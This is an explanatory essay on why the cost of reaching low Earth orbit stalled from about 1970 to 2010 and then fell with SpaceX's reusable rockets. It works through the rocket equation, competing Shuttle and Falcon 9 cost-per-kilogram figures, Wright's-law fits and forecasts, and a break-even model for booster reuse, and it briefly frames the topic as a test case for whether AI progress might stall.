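# Why the Cost of Reaching Orbit Stalled for Decades and Then Fell, and What This Suggests about AI Progress

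## How rockets reach orbit and how launches are bought

A launch vehicle is a rocket that carries a payload, such as a satellite or a crewed capsule, into space. Most payloads go to low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km above the ground, which is also the standard destination for comparing rockets. The cost of putting a kilogram there barely fell from about 1970 to 2010. It then fell several-fold after SpaceX, founded by Elon Musk in 2002, entered the market and later began to reuse part of its rockets. The episode is a useful test case for why technologies stop improving, and it bears on whether progress in artificial intelligence could stall in a similar way and who might restart it.

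### Orbital speed and the rocket equation

Gaining speed is a bigger part of reaching orbit than gaining height. The International Space Station circles about 400 km up. *The Tyranny (and Power) of Rocket Travel*, an astronaut's article in Smithsonian magazine, compares this to the distance from Houston to Dallas. A rocket that climbed straight up to that height and stopped would fall back. To stay up, a spacecraft has to move sideways at about 7.8 km per second, so fast that the Earth's surface curves away beneath it as quickly as it falls.

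A rocket gains speed by throwing mass backwards, and it has to carry that mass with it. The propellant for the last minute of the climb is dead weight during all the earlier minutes. NASA's *Ideal Rocket Equation* derives the consequence from the conservation of momentum:

Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the speed the rocket gains, vₑ is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ is its mass at ignition, m₁ is its mass after the propellant is used up, and ln is the natural logarithm. Solving for the mass ratio a rocket needs gives m₀ / m₁ = e^(Δv / vₑ). The ratio grows exponentially with Δv, so doubling Δv squares the ratio.

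A rocket that weighs 100 tonnes at lift-off and has an exhaust speed of 3.19 km per second (a value from a student problem in Embry-Riddle's *Worked Examples*) needs a mass ratio of about 11.5 to gain 7.8 km per second. About 91 tonnes must therefore be propellant, which leaves less than 9 tonnes for the tanks, engines and payload together. NASA's example uses hydrogen and oxygen, a more energetic propellant, and has a mass ratio of about 10, with roughly 1% of the lift-off weight left for payload.

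That 1% is somewhat pessimistic. In *LEO on the Cheap*, John London, a US Air Force officer, reports lift-off masses of 27 kg per kilogram of payload for the Atlas IIA rocket, 45 kg for the Delta II and 87 kg for the Space Shuttle (London, 1994). Only the Shuttle comes close to NASA's figure, partly because it carried wings, landing gear and a crew cabin into orbit on every flight.

### Why rockets have stages

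The example so far has left out gravity and air resistance, which slow the rocket on the way up. With them included, the engines have to supply about 9.3 km per second in total, and only 5.4 of the 100 tonnes remain when the propellant runs out. If tanks and engines make up 6% of the weight of a fuelled stage, as the Embry-Riddle problem assumes, they weigh about 6 tonnes, so the rocket cannot reach orbit even with nothing on board.

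Suppose the same 100 tonnes is split into two stages that each supply half the speed. The first stage burns about 77 tonnes of propellant, then drops away with about 5 tonnes of empty hardware. The remaining 18 tonnes continue with full tanks and without the first stage's empty weight, and about 3.4 tonnes of payload reach orbit. The engines and materials are unchanged. Neil deGrasse Tyson (2005) explains that on the Apollo flights to the Moon, the craft got lighter at each stage, so the remaining fuel went further.

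The first stage, called the booster, has most of the engines and powers the early part of the climb. The upper stage finishes the climb and releases the payload. Starship, the largest SpaceX rocket, has 33 engines on the booster and six on the upper stage (Boyle, 2026, *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*). On most rockets, a light shell called the fairing protects the payload until the air thins out.

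The Space Shuttle had a different layout, with an airplane-like orbiter that held the crew, the payload and three main engines. These engines drew propellant from a large external tank. Two solid rocket boosters, strapped to the sides of the tank, supplied most of the thrust at lift-off.

### Where the money goes

Propellant makes up nine-tenths of a rocket's weight but very little of the price of a launch. Fortune (2017) put the fuel for a flight of Falcon 9, SpaceX's main rocket, at $200,000 to $300,000, against a launch price of $61.2 million. Space Insider's *How Much Does Rocket Fuel Really Cost?* gives a higher estimate of about $512,000, based on what the US defence department pays for kerosene and liquid oxygen, but this is still less than 1% of the launch price.

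Most of the cost of a launch is hardware. Inverse's *SpaceX* reports a breakdown that Musk gave in 2018 for the cost of a Falcon 9 launch: 60% for the booster, 20% for the upper stage, 10% for the fairing and 10% for the launch itself. In 2013 he had put the booster at 75% of the price, which includes profit as well as cost. These are round numbers from the seller, but both suggest that when a rocket flies only once, most of what the customer pays for falls into the sea or burns up in the atmosphere.

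The hardware is expensive because people make it slowly, by hand and in tiny numbers. London divided the cost of various machines by their empty weight, in 1993 dollars:

| Machine | Cost per kilogram of hardware |
|---|---|
| Car | $7 |
| Commercial jet | $880 |
| F-15 fighter | $2,650 |
| Atlas IIA rocket | $6,530 |
| Space Shuttle orbiter | $29,280 |

The orbiter and the aircraft fly many times, so the fairest comparison for a throwaway rocket is probably the car, and the rocket compares poorly. London also reports that a single ring-shaped fuel pipe for the Titan IV, a large military rocket, took about 423 hours of work, more than half of it supervision and quality checks. A supplier of strap-on motors for the Delta rocket described six a month as "a pretty big production rate".

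Labour at the launch site adds to this. *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (Jones, 2018) quotes an earlier study that counted 10,000 contractors and 1,000 civil servants in the Shuttle's launch operations. The programme had to pay them whether or not a Shuttle was flying.

Physics did not keep the price of reaching orbit high. The astronaut in Smithsonian magazine estimates that each kilogram in orbit holds about 32 megajoules of energy, or about 9 kilowatt-hours, which would cost a dollar or two as household electricity. No rocket puts all of its energy into the payload, so the cost of propellant is a more practical minimum. Space Insider's estimate of that cost, spread over the 22,800 kg that SpaceX advertises as Falcon 9's full capacity, comes to about $22 per kilogram, less than a hundredth of the advertised price. The Space Review's *Increasing the profit ratio* imagines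 a rocket whose every part flies 100 times, and finds that construction and consumables would come to about 1.3% of the price at the time. That figure leaves out the people who inspect and relaunch the vehicle, and the Shuttle showed that their work can be a large expense.

### Expendable rockets, reusable rockets and flight rate

An expendable rocket flies only once, so the maker of the Delta II had to build a new one for each launch.

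A reusable rocket brings some or all of its stages back to fly again. The Shuttle's orbiter and solid rocket boosters returned, but each flight needed a new external tank. Falcon 9's booster lands and flies again, but its upper stage does not, so the Shuttle and Falcon 9 are both only partly reusable. SpaceX designed both stages of Starship to be reused. When Starship first reached orbit in September 2026, the company had recovered boosters but had not yet caught an upper stage at the launch tower (Foust 2026, *Starship (finally) reaches orbit*).

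The cost per launch depends on a rocket's flight rate, the number of times it launches per year, because launch pads, factories and standing crews cost much the same however often it flies. *Implications of Ultra-Low-Cost Access to Space* (Harrison, Hunter and colleagues, 2017) gives figures for United Launch Alliance, the US military's main launch supplier. For 2016 the military budgeted about $760 million to maintain the company's launch infrastructure, and the Air Force's share was three-quarters, or $570 million. The Air Force bought four rockets that year at about $170 million each, excluding fixed costs. Its share of the fixed costs added another $143 million per rocket, but would have added only $14 million if spread over forty rockets.

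### Cost-plus and fixed-price contracts

Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer repays the supplier's costs and adds a fee. If a company expects to spend $100 million developing an engine for the government but spends $150 million, the government pays the $150 million plus the fee.

A fixed-price contract pays an agreed sum whatever the work costs the supplier. If the sum for an engine is $110 million and the work costs $150 million, the supplier loses $40 million. If the work costs $80 million, the supplier keeps the remaining $30 million.

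American space programmes have used both cost-plus and fixed-price contracts. *Old Space, New Space* (Gaetani and Whalley, 2026), a study of space patents, describes an older pattern in which NASA, the US civil space agency, set the design and requirements, and established aerospace firms built the parts, mostly under cost-plus contracts. NASA was still buying the International Space Station this way when construction began in 1998. In 2006 it started a programme called Commercial Orbital Transportation Services, under which it specified what it wanted carried to the station and paid firms fixed sums as they reached agreed milestones. The firms had more control over design and bore more of the risk. Explanations of the stall often discuss who pays for cost overruns.

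### Who builds rockets and who buys launches

NASA has both sold and bought launches. It operated the Shuttle and for a time carried commercial satellites on it. After the loss of Challenger in 1986, the Reagan administration moved most of that business to private rockets, and in 1990 Congress told NASA to buy launches from commercial providers wherever feasible.

The US military is the other major American customer. Its Atlas, Delta and Titan rockets descended from ballistic missiles of the 1950s, whose designers wanted maximum performance at minimum weight and had little reason to care about cost. In the 1990s, *Toward Leaner Launchers* in Air & Space Forces Magazine described an Air Force that still depended on missile-based boosters while it waited for a new generation.

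McDonnell Douglas made the Delta until Boeing bought the firm in 1997. General Dynamics developed the Atlas, which later passed to Lockheed Martin. In 2006 Boeing and Lockheed Martin put the two rocket families into a joint venture, United Launch Alliance. Jones, a NASA engineer, calls the venture a monopoly whose main customer was the US government.

According to Harrison and colleagues, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, spent far more on space than any other country until the mid-1990s. Arianespace, a European company, sells launches on the Ariane rockets. Jones writes that Russia and Arianespace, both heavily subsidised by governments, took most of the commercial launch market from United Launch Alliance. A low price from either is therefore weak evidence of a low cost.

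SpaceX sells launches to NASA, the US military and commercial satellite operators, and it launches its own satellites for Starlink, its internet service. Blue Origin, another privately financed American firm, has also developed boosters that land and fly again.

### Timeline

The earlier dates follow Gaetani and Whalley, and the first orbits of Falcon 1 and Starship follow Foust.

- **October 1957:** The Soviet Union launches Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite.
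- **July 1969:** Apollo 11 lands on the Moon.
- **April 1981:** The Space Shuttle makes its first flight.
- **1984:** Congress passes the Commercial Space Launch Act.
- **28 January 1986:** The Shuttle Challenger breaks apart after launch.
- **2006:** Boeing and Lockheed Martin form United Launch Alliance; NASA starts Commercial Orbital Transportation Services.
- **28 September 2008:** SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, reaches orbit on its fourth attempt.
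- **2010:** Falcon 9 makes its first flight.
- **21 December 2015:** SpaceX lands a Falcon 9 booster after an orbital launch.
- **March 2017:** SpaceX launches the SES-10 satellite on a used booster.
- **28 September 2026:** Starship reaches orbit on its 14th test flight.

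## What cost per kilogram measures and how flat it stayed

Cost per kilogram is the cost of a flight divided by a payload mass. Both can be defined in several ways, and for some rockets the choice of definitions changes the result more than forty years of engineering did. The Space Shuttle is the clearest example because American auditors and researchers calculated its cost in so many ways.

### Price, marginal cost and programme cost

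The launch price is what a customer pays, including any profit for the seller. The marginal cost is what one additional flight costs the operator, with the pads, factories and staff already in place. The programme cost is total spending on the vehicle, including development, divided by the number of flights.

In 1985 the Reagan administration was deciding what NASA should charge satellite owners for a Shuttle flight. Hanushek (1985), deputy director of the Congressional Budget Office, gave a Senate subcommittee five costs for the same flight, in 1982 dollars. One more flight would cost $42 million, or $76 million with a share of a new orbiter for the extra customers. Averaging all the running costs over all the flights gave $84 million. Adding orbiters and equipment raised the average to $106 million, and adding research and development raised it to $150 million. All five assumed 24 flights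 a year. At 12 flights a year, the $150 million figure rose to $258 million. Customers paid $38 million plus some fees, which was less than the lowest of the five.

The Shuttle never flew more than nine times in a year. *Space Transportation* (1993), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, gives NASA's estimates for that year: a marginal cost of $44.4 million per flight and an average operating cost of $413.5 million. The average was much higher because about 90% of the operating cost was fixed. Neither figure included the $30.2 billion NASA had already spent on development, reusable hardware and facilities. NASA used the marginal cost to calculate the cost of launching a payload. GAO wanted it to use the average for the planned space station, which would take up most of the flights, but NASA refused.

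Pielke (2011), working with his colleague Rad Byerly, calculated in *Space Shuttle Costs* that Congress and NASA spent more than $192 billion on the Shuttle from 1971 to 2010, in 2010 dollars. It flew 131 times, so the average was about $1.5 billion per flight, or $1.2 billion counting only the operational years, from 1982. In Pielke's yearly table, spending depended little on how often the Shuttle flew. The programme cost $4.1 billion in 1997, when the Shuttle flew eight times, and $5.0 billion in 2004, when it did not fly.

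### Capacity and mass delivered

Jones gets the best-known figure for the Shuttle, about $54,500 per kilogram, by dividing Pielke's $1.5 billion per launch by 27,500 kg, the most the vehicle could carry to low Earth orbit.

No Shuttle ever carried 27,500 kg. According to NASA's *Space Shuttle Era Facts* (2012), the heaviest payload was the Chandra X-ray telescope with its upper stage, at 25 tons, or about 22,700 kg if these are US tons. The Shuttle could take only 16,050 kg to the International Space Station, whose orbit is harder to reach from Florida. Scientific American put the Shuttles' total cargo at 3,513,638 pounds, which over 135 flights averages about 11,800 kg per flight, or 43% of the 27,500 kg maximum.

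The table below combines these sums and masses. It converts the older figures to 2010 dollars with the price index behind Pielke's table.

| Money per flight | Mass | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost in 1993, $63 million | 27,500 kg (capacity) | $2,300 |
| First price to outside customers, $77 million | 27,500 kg | $2,800 |
| Average operating cost in 1993, $588 million | 27,500 kg | $21,400 |
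| Programme cost, $1.5 billion | 27,500 kg | $54,500 |
| Programme cost, $1.5 billion | 16,050 kg (capacity to the Station) | $93,500 |
| Programme cost, $1.5 billion | 11,800 kg (average cargo) | $127,000 |

The highest figure is 55 times the lowest, for the same vehicle. Marginal cost is the right figure for deciding whether to add a flight to a programme already running, while deciding whether to build the vehicle at all requires the programme cost. Comparisons between rockets usually use the Shuttle's programme cost, which is harsh because most of the other rockets appear at a price or production cost that excludes development. Any figure per kilogram also ignores the crew. In *An Analysis and Review of Measures and Relationships in Space Transportation Affordability*, NASA analysts noted that the Shuttle looks very affordable as a way of taking people to space.

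### What the usual Falcon 9 figure divides

The standard figure for Falcon 9 is $2,720 per kilogram. Jones obtained it in 2018 by dividing SpaceX's advertised price of $62 million by the advertised capacity of 22,800 kg.

Falcon 9's listed price and maximum capacity apply to different kinds of flight. SpaceX's *Capabilities & Services* (2022) lists a price of $67 million and a capacity of 50,265 pounds, with a footnote that this capacity is the maximum for a fully expendable vehicle. (The sheet prints 22,000 kg beside the pounds, but 50,265 pounds is 22,800 kg.) AIAA, the American aerospace engineers' society, attaches the same footnote to its Falcon 9 entry. The $67 million buys up to 5.5 tonnes to geosynchronous transfer orbit, a stretched orbit on the way to the height where many communications satellites work. That is a third less than the 8.3 tonnes the sheet lists as the rocket's full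 capacity to that orbit, because the booster has to keep enough fuel to land.

The sheet has no matching limit for low Earth orbit. If the rocket lost a third of its capacity there too, a recoverable flight would carry about 15,100 kg, and the 2018 price would come to $4,100 per kilogram. The true loss is probably smaller. The empty upper stage weighs the same on every flight, so it makes up more of the mass that reaches a higher orbit, and any reduction in that mass cuts the payload by a larger fraction. The cost of a full recoverable flight to low Earth orbit in 2018 therefore lay between $2,720 and $4,100 per kilogram.

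Jones's result that launch had become 20 times cheaper comes from dividing $54,500 by $2,720, which compares the Shuttle's programme cost with Falcon 9's price. Using the Shuttle's marginal cost, or the price NASA first charged, would make the two roughly equal. That would be a worse comparison, because taxpayers covered most of the Shuttle's real cost, while SpaceX has to cover its costs from what it charges. Leaving out Falcon 9's development makes little difference. In *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program*, Zapata estimated the original development cost at about $360 million in 2017 dollars, which adds less than $4 million per flight when spread over 100 flights.

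The factor of 20 also shrinks when the cargo has to reach the Space Station, because Falcon 9 needs a separate capsule, Dragon, to deliver it. Jones compared the most each system could carry there and found that the cost fell by a factor of four, from about $106,000 to $25,000 per kilogram in 2018 dollars. Zapata, a NASA cost analyst, counted only cargo that arrived and included NASA's cost for a failed SpaceX launch. He found a cost per kilogram of about $272,000 for the Shuttle and $89,000 for SpaceX, a factor of three.

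Other choices of cost and payload reverse the ranking. Jones describes a NASA engineer, Ravi Margasahayam, who argued in 2016 that SpaceX had made cargo more expensive. Margasahayam compared a $500 million Shuttle flight carrying a nearly full load of 50,000 pounds with what a Dragon had actually carried on one trip. His Shuttle figures included only a third of the programme cost and used the capacity to a lower orbit, while Falcon 9 was given neither advantage. SpaceX was cheaper when both were measured the same way.

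### The record rocket by rocket

Jones charted the cost of reaching low Earth orbit for 36 launch systems by the year each first flew, in 2018 dollars per kilogram. The cost fell steeply at first, from about $895,000 for Vanguard, a small American rocket of 1957, to $168,000 for the Delta E of 1960, $31,000 for the Titan II of 1962, and $5,200 for the Saturn V, which took astronauts to the Moon.

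The cost then stopped falling. The 22 systems in Jones's table that first flew between 1970 and 2000 average $18,500 per kilogram, and most lie between $10,000 and $32,000. The averages by decade show no progress within the period either. They are about $14,000 for systems of the 1970s, $21,500 for the 1980s (or $15,000 without the Shuttle) and $18,400 for the 1990s.

In the table, only three Soviet designs and SpaceX's two Falcons cost less per kilogram than the Saturn V. Part of the Saturn V's advantage comes from its size, and few payloads need a rocket that lifts 140 tonnes. Jones does not state whether its $728 million per launch includes any development costs. Even so, no American rocket available in 1995 was as cheap per kilogram as the Saturn V had been in 1968.

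Jones counts seven launch systems from 1970 to 2000 that cost under $10,000 per kilogram, all of them Soviet or Chinese, though his table puts only five below that price. The other two, the Long March 2C and the Rockot, are listed at $10,000 and $10,400. He warns that governments may have subsidised these systems, but their low prices still show that the stall was uneven and that customers could buy cheap launches if their governments allowed it.

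The table is rough in other ways. It seems to list one Soviet rocket from 1967 twice, as "Cosmos" at $12,400 and as "Kosmos" at $8,000, from different sources. It lists Falcon 9 under 2010, the year it first flew, but with its 2018 price and capacity, so the drop looks more sudden than it was. It also counts every system once, whether it flew a handful of times or hundreds.

The other widely used series comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. *Space Launch to Low Earth Orbit* (Roberts, 2022) divides each vehicle's median launch cost by its maximum capacity. For most vehicles the cost is the "unit flyaway cost", an aircraft industry term that covers manufacturing, overheads, continuing engineering and quality control. For some older rockets, Roberts could find only figures that may include research and development, which would make those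 rockets look more expensive and exaggerate the decline since then.

Roberts found that cost per kilogram declined gradually from 1957 to 2005 and more steeply from 2005 to 2020. He describes a gradual decline rather than a stall because he treats 1957 to 2005 as one trend, including the steep early years that Jones separates out. Without adjusting for inflation, cost per kilogram rose from 1957 to 2005. By the index in Pielke's table, American prices roughly quadrupled between 1971 and 2005, so a launcher whose cost in dollars tripled over those years would count as an improvement.

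Our World in Data's *Cost of space launches to low Earth orbit* (2025) republishes the CSIS figures for vehicles from 1962 to 2019 in 2021 dollars, with the same mix of definitions.

### The record launch by launch

*From Sputnik to Starship* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2026) presents a cost series that accounts for how often each rocket flew. It covers 4,405 launches from 1960 to 2025 and more than 330 rocket configurations. The series uses unit flyaway cost in 2024 dollars, explicitly excluding research and development, and converts the capacity of every launch to its low Earth orbit equivalent. When a configuration had no cost figure, Terzi and Nicoli sometimes used that of its closest relative.

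The average cost per kilogram in their data fell from $87,023 in 1960 to $3,868 in 2025, a 22-fold reduction. It dropped to about $20,000 by the early 1970s, rose slightly when the Saturn V retired, stayed level until the early 1990s, and then fell again. The stall in their data ends well before Falcon 9, while in Jones's chart it lasts until 2010.

Both can be right, because an average over launches can fall without any rocket becoming cheaper. If one rocket costs $20,000 per kilogram, another costs $5,000, and each carries half the world's payload, the average is $12,500. If customers then switch until the cheaper rocket carries three-quarters of the payload, the average falls 30%, to $8,750, even though neither rocket's cost has changed.

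Terzi and Nicoli separated the effect of the shift to cheaper rocket families from cost reductions within each family. Before 1995, the shift accounted for the entire decline, and costs within families rose. After 1995 both contributed, but the shift contributed more. They point out that Cold War governments wanted to launch on their own rockets whatever the cost. Once that constraint loosened, customers could turn to the cheap Soviet designs in Jones's table, some of which dated from the 1960s. That probably explains part of the decline in the 1990s, which would mean that the world was making better use of old rockets while few new ones improved on them.

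The series uses capacity throughout, so its 2025 figure has the same weakness as the usual Falcon 9 number. The University of Cambridge's press release on the study, *Space cargo costs could fall more than 90% by 2040*, puts the 2025 payload at about 4,900 tonnes. Terzi and Nicoli cite 165 Falcon 9 launches that year. At 22.8 tonnes each, the capacity of an expendable Falcon 9, those launches come to 3,760 tonnes, or 77% of the total. Terzi and Nicoli put SpaceX's share at roughly 75%, so they seem to have counted every Falcon 9 at its expendable capacity.

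Estimates of the mass actually launched are lower. BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review* lists 2,700 tonnes of spacecraft, and Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics*, a long-running catalogue, lists 3,194 tonnes. Dividing the same spending by those masses raises the 2025 average to between $5,900 and $7,000 per kilogram. The trend would change only if rockets used to fly fuller or emptier than they do now, which Terzi and Nicoli did not measure.

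### Wright's law and thirteen doublings

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of many products falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. The pattern goes by the names Wright's law and the experience curve. Terzi and Nicoli fitted it to launch in this form:

log(cₜ) = θ + β × log(Mₜ)

The model is cₜ = θMₜ^β, where cₜ is the average cost per kilogram in year t, Mₜ is the total payload capacity launched up to that year, and θ is a constant. The estimate of β is about −0.34, so each doubling of Mₜ cuts the cost by about 21% (21.2% with less rounding).

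For comparison, they put the fall at 20.2% for solar panels between 1975 and 2019 and 15.5% for nineteenth-century Atlantic freight. Overall, the cost of solar panels fell 99.8% between 1975 and 2023, compared with 85.3% for launch, because the world installed so many more panels.

The 2025 cost is 4.4% of the 1960 cost. If each doubling of cumulative payload multiplies the cost by 0.788, that fall corresponds to about 13 doublings (0.788^13 is 0.045), or an 8,192-fold increase. Data from Jonathan's Space Pages imply that the world had launched about 43,700 tonnes of payload by the end of 2025, counting the Shuttle orbiters themselves. Dividing this by 8,192 gives a starting total of about five tonnes, less than one Falcon 9 carries today.

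The total tonnage launched doubled very quickly at first because it started from so little. Suppose the world had launched the same tonnage every year from 1957. The total would have doubled after one more year, then after another two, four, eight and sixteen. It would have reached 13 years' worth by 1970 and 53 by 2010, doubling only twice in the forty years of the stall. If each doubling cut the cost per kilogram by 21.2%, the cost would have fallen 38%, from $20,000 to about $12,400. That is an average decline of only 1.2% a year.

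This is a strong reason not to read the stall as a complete failure to learn. Doublings were scarce after the burst of the 1960s, so even an industry learning at its long-run rate would have looked sluggish for decades. But it would still have cut its costs by more than a third, and the evidence suggests that the actual industry did not. Jones's averages are no lower in the 1990s than in the 1970s. Terzi and Nicoli found a flat average until the early 1990s and rising costs within rocket families. Over the whole period, they estimate that cost within a family falls by only about 6% per doubling, against 21.2% for launch as a whole.

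A third possibility is that the industry lost know-how as skilled workers retired and suppliers closed. Cumulative payload doesn't capture this loss because it can only go up. *Competition, Procurement and Learning-by-Doing in the Space Launch Industry* (Su, Yang and Sweeting, 2026) models the American launch market, with know-how for each rocket that grows with launches and also fades. With few flights a year, much of the new experience may only have replaced what was lost. The paper cannot show how much this mattered, because it has no data on what launches cost the companies and takes the rate at which experience lowers cost from industry sources.

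### Whether one curve fits

A single rate of 21.2% describes neither half of the period well. When Terzi and Nicoli split the data at 1989, they found a 17% fall per doubling before and 44% after. Their statistical test for the year in which the relationship changed most gave 2010, which they suspect reflects the arrival of Falcon 9.

Measured by payload, too, accumulated experience can explain some of the stall but very little of the fall that followed. Payload grew by about 4% a year from 2000 to 2019 and by 31% a year after 2020. Working backwards at these rates from 4,900 tonnes in 2025 gives roughly 26,000 tonnes of capacity launched after 2010. That brought the cumulative total to some 43,700 tonnes, a little over one doubling. At the fitted rate, this growth should have cut costs by about a quarter, but the cheapest American ride became several times cheaper.

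The good fit of the curve is weaker evidence than it looks. Wright's law accounts for 79% of the variation in cost since 1960 and 95% since 2000. Now suppose that cost falls at a steady rate a for reasons unrelated to launching, such as better electronics, while cumulative payload M happens to grow at a steady rate g:

c = c₀ × e^(−at)  and  M = M₀ × e^(gt)

If cost c falls exponentially over time at rate a, and cumulative output M grows exponentially at rate g, then c = c₀ × (M / M₀)^(−a/g). This is Wright's law with β = −a/g, so the law fits perfectly even if experience has no effect on cost. Terzi and Nicoli also fitted cost to the date alone, with a steady fall of 2.9% a year, and accounted for 74% of the variation since 1960 and 91% since 2000. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of learning from the passage of time with these data.

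Causation can also run the other way, since cheaper launches lead people to launch more. In Terzi and Nicoli's data, the break in cost comes in 2010 and the surge in payload only around 2020, as we would expect if lower cost increased demand. Much of that payload is SpaceX's Starlink satellites. Su and colleagues note that Starlink also added quickly to Falcon 9's launch experience, so the influence probably runs both ways. If so, the fitted 21.2% combines the effect of experience on cost with the effect of cost on demand, and we shouldn't expect subsidising an extra doubling of launches to lower cost by a fifth.

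### The projections to 2040

Terzi and Nicoli's central forecast is that the average cost will fall to about $1,600 per kilogram in 2030 and $300 in 2040 ($1,569 and $273 in the University of Cambridge release). They assume that yearly payload will keep growing at 13.3%, its average rate since 2010, and so reach about 32,000 tonnes in 2040.

This growth would add about 230,000 tonnes by 2040, or roughly 2.6 further doublings. At the headline rate of 21.2% per doubling, cost would fall only to about $2,000 per kilogram. Reaching the headline forecast of $273 would take a fall of more than 60% per doubling. The forecast is that low because Terzi and Nicoli based it on the steeper slope they estimated for the years since 2010.

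They prefer the steeper one partly because, when they fitted the model to data up to 2015 and forecast the next ten years, it tended to predict costs that were too high. Their most cautious scenario, in which payload grows much more slowly, still has cost falling 45% by 2030 and 75% by 2040. But all of these scenarios keep the post-2010 slope and vary only the payload. Terzi told Space.com that space is at a structural break and that "forecasting at moments of structural break is very hard in general" (Choi, *Rocket launch costs have dropped 96% since 1960*).

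The forecasts are also for cost rather than price, and a company that carries three-quarters of the world's payload has little reason to pass all of its savings on to customers. The steep slope comes from only fifteen years and a little over one doubling, during which one company introduced a new rocket and then learned to reuse its boosters. Extending that slope to 2040 assumes that Starship or a rival will bring a second improvement of that size.

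## When reusing a rocket saves money

Reusing a booster spreads the cost of building it over several flights, but the operator has to pay for recovery and refurbishment, and the rocket carries less on each flight. A short calculation shows when reuse saves money and how much of the fall in launch cost since 2010 it could explain.

### The break-even condition

Suppose an expendable rocket's booster costs B and everything else on the flight (the upper stage, the fairing and launch operations) costs U. If the rocket carries a payload of M kilograms, the cost per kilogram is (B + U) / M.

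Now suppose the booster flies n times. Each flight bears B/n of its cost, plus an amount F for recovering it and getting it ready again. The payload also shrinks, because the booster has to keep some fuel for landing and carries legs, steering fins and a stronger airframe. If p is the payload penalty, the share of capacity lost in this way, the rocket carries M × (1 − p). M then appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, so reuse is cheaper per kilogram when

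(B/n + F + U) / (1 − p) < B + U

Dividing by B + U turns every cost into a share of the expendable launch. Writing these shares as b, f and u, with b + u = 1, the cost per kilogram relative to the expendable rocket is

c = (b/n + f + u) / (1 − p)

Musk's 2018 breakdown put the booster at 60% of the cost of a Falcon 9 launch, so take b = 0.60 and u = 0.40. Suppose recovery and refurbishment cost a tenth as much as a new booster, so f = 0.06, and the payload penalty is 30%. The table gives c for a full rocket and for a payload light enough to fly on either version.

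| Flights per booster | Full rocket | Payload that fits either way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| 37 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| No limit | 0.66 | 0.46 |

With a full rocket, reuse loses money at two flights and saves 6% at three. Solving the condition for n gives the exact threshold:

n > b / (b − p − f)

In the example, the threshold is 0.60 / 0.24, or 2.5 flights. It is very sensitive to the three quantities in the denominator. If the penalty and the refurbishment share add up to at least as much as the booster's share of the cost, reuse never saves money, however many times the booster flies.

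### Why booster reuse cannot cut costs tenfold

As n grows, b/n shrinks towards zero, and c approaches (f + u) / (1 − p), which is 0.66 in the example. Most of the saving comes from the early flights, so flying a booster 37 times rather than ten lowers the cost per kilogram only from 0.74 to 0.68.

Improving the booster alone can cut the cost by a factor of 2.5 at most, because even if boosters lasted forever, needed no refurbishment and did not reduce payload, the operator would still pay the 0.40 for everything else. With a 30% payload penalty, a tenfold fall would require f + u to drop from 0.46 to 0.07. To achieve that, the operator would have to reuse the upper stage as well, as Starship is designed to do.

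Reusing the fairing helps a little. The fairing accounts for about 10% of the cost in Musk's breakdown, so eliminating that cost would lower the limit from 0.66 to 0.51. In 2018, when SpaceX had reflown only a few boosters, Jones similarly thought that reuse might halve Falcon 9's costs. Analysts that Fortune cited in 2017 expected reuse to lower the price by about 20% and raise SpaceX's profit margin per launch by about half.

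Booster reuse therefore cannot explain most of the fall in cost per kilogram from the average 1970–2000 system in Jones's table to Falcon 9, which costs about a seventh as much.

### Payloads that do not fill the rocket

The payload penalty matters only if somebody wants the lost capacity. A customer with a single ten-tonne satellite pays for a whole flight, whether the rocket could have lifted 16 tonnes or 23, so the fair comparison is cost per flight, without dividing by 1 − p. On that basis, reuse saves money from the second flight. Falcon 9 often flies with capacity to spare, because many satellites are light for their size or weigh less than the rocket can lift.

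The payload penalty is a real loss for a customer who can always add more cargo, such as Starlink. SpaceX could put more Starlink satellites on a rocket that did not have to save fuel for landing. SpaceX reports launching 2,213 tonnes in 2025. Over 165 Falcon 9 flights, that averages about 13.4 tonnes each, or 59% of the rocket's expendable capacity to low Earth orbit, which is less than the 70% the example assumes. But some of those flights went to higher orbits, where the rocket can carry less, so the average does not show how many had room to spare.

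Some payloads are too heavy for a rocket to launch if it also has to land its booster. The operator must then expend the booster or use a bigger rocket, so an operator whose customers mostly need the rocket's full capacity gains little from learning to land boosters.

### Fixed costs and flight rate

So far the booster has had a set cost, but the cost of building one depends on how many the factory builds. Let K be the yearly cost of keeping the factory and its staff, and v the extra materials and labour for each booster. An operator that launches L times a year and flies each booster n times needs L/n new boosters a year. Each costs K / (L/n) + v, and spreading that over n flights gives

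booster cost per flight = K/L + v/n

Flying each booster more often reduces v/n but leaves K/L unchanged. K/L falls only if the operator launches more often or shrinks the factory.

Suppose an operator launches eight times a year and half of the booster's 0.60 is the fixed cost of the factory. If each booster flies ten times, the operator needs less than one new booster a year but still pays for the factory. The booster cost per flight falls to 0.33 rather than 0.06, and c for a full rocket is 0.79 / 0.70, or 1.13, so reuse makes each kilogram 13% more expensive. With 80 launches a year, the factory would again build eight boosters a year, the booster would cost 0.06 per flight, and c would be 0.74, as in the table.

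The split between K and v is invented, but SpaceX has had a mild version of the problem. In 2025 it added $51 million to its reserves for surplus and outdated stock, mainly because reuse had reduced demand for rocket and spacecraft parts. The effect is limited because every Falcon flight still needs a new upper stage, which uses a version of the booster's Merlin engine.

Developing reuse is another fixed cost. *How much does it cost to launch a reused Falcon 9?*, an article from 2020, reports Musk's figure of about $1 billion for this. It also estimates that a launch on a new Falcon 9 cost SpaceX about $50 million, including $30 million for the booster. With those figures, the example gives a saving of $24 million per flight when boosters fly ten times and the payload fits whether or not the booster is recovered. Repaying $1 billion would take about 42 flights, which is more than five years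 at eight launches a year or three months at SpaceX's 2025 rate.

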